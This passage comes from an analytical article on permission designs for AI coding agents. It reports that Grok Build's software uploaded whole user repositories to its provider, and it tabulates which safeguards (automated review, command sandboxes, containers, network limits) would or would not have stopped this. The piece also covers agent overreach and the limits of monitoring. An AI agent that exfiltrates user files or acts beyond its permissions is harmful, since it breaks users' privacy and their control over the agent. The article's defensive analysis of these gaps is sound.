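Most of these designs would not have stopped Grok Build from uploading whole repositories. Automated review covers only the actions a model requests, and Grok Build's model had not requested the uploads. YoloFS and Claude Code's built-in sandbox have the same limit, because they cover only the commands an agent runs, not the program that runs those commands.

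| Design | Effect on an upload by the agent's own software |
|---|---|
| More informative dialog | Lets the user refuse, if the provider discloses the upload |
| Automated review | None |
| Sandbox around commands only | None |
| YoloFS | None |
| Container or virtual machine around the whole program | Limits the upload to files the user placed inside |
| Network limits around the whole program | Block other addresses, but not the provider's own |
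| Model on the user's machine, with no network access | Prevents the upload |

Restricting network access would have given only partial protection against Grok Build, because some of its uploads went to an address the agent needed to work. A container with only the necessary files would have been more reliable, because the program can't upload files it has no access to. Files inside the container can still be uploaded, however, and Anthropic warns that isolation "does not change what is sent to the model".

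Of the 21 proposals that Michael and Roesner reviewed, only one, GAAP, treats the agent's provider as a possible threat. The others assume that the provider is trustworthy and guard against the agent's mistakes, hostile content or tools from other companies. Those dangers are common, so it is reasonable to start with them. But a user who installs one of these systems to keep files private from the provider may be relying on protection that its designers did not try to build.

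### Why some prompts should remain

Detection rates are only meaningful for prompts that have a correct answer, and many have none. Suppose an agent asks to email a finished report to a client. The address is right and the report contains nothing harmful, so an automated reviewer has no reason to object. The user may still want to wait until Monday, or may need her manager's approval first. A prompt lets her express a preference or exercise authority the agent doesn't have.

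The students in Pochampally and colleagues' study evidently wanted this kind of control over their emails. Auto mode also keeps some prompts. Users can write rules that always require one, and Claude Code prompts the user before it uses certain outside tools, whatever the classifier's result would have been. For organisations that use Anthropic's settings for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, sessions start in manual mode by default.

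Users could instead state their preferences in advance, but general rules are hard to write well. Someone who is happy for an assistant to share her calendar with colleagues may not want it to share the week when she has a job interview. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, people who set standing rules blocked less overreach than people who answered each prompt.

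Keeping every prompt would bring back the fatigue, and showing fewer would not by itself make people good at spotting danger, since Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session. It makes more sense to leave destructive commands mainly to sandboxes and automated review, and to ask users about things their answer can settle, such as who may receive a file, whether to publish something, or which folders a provider may see. No published test has compared this approach with the alternatives.
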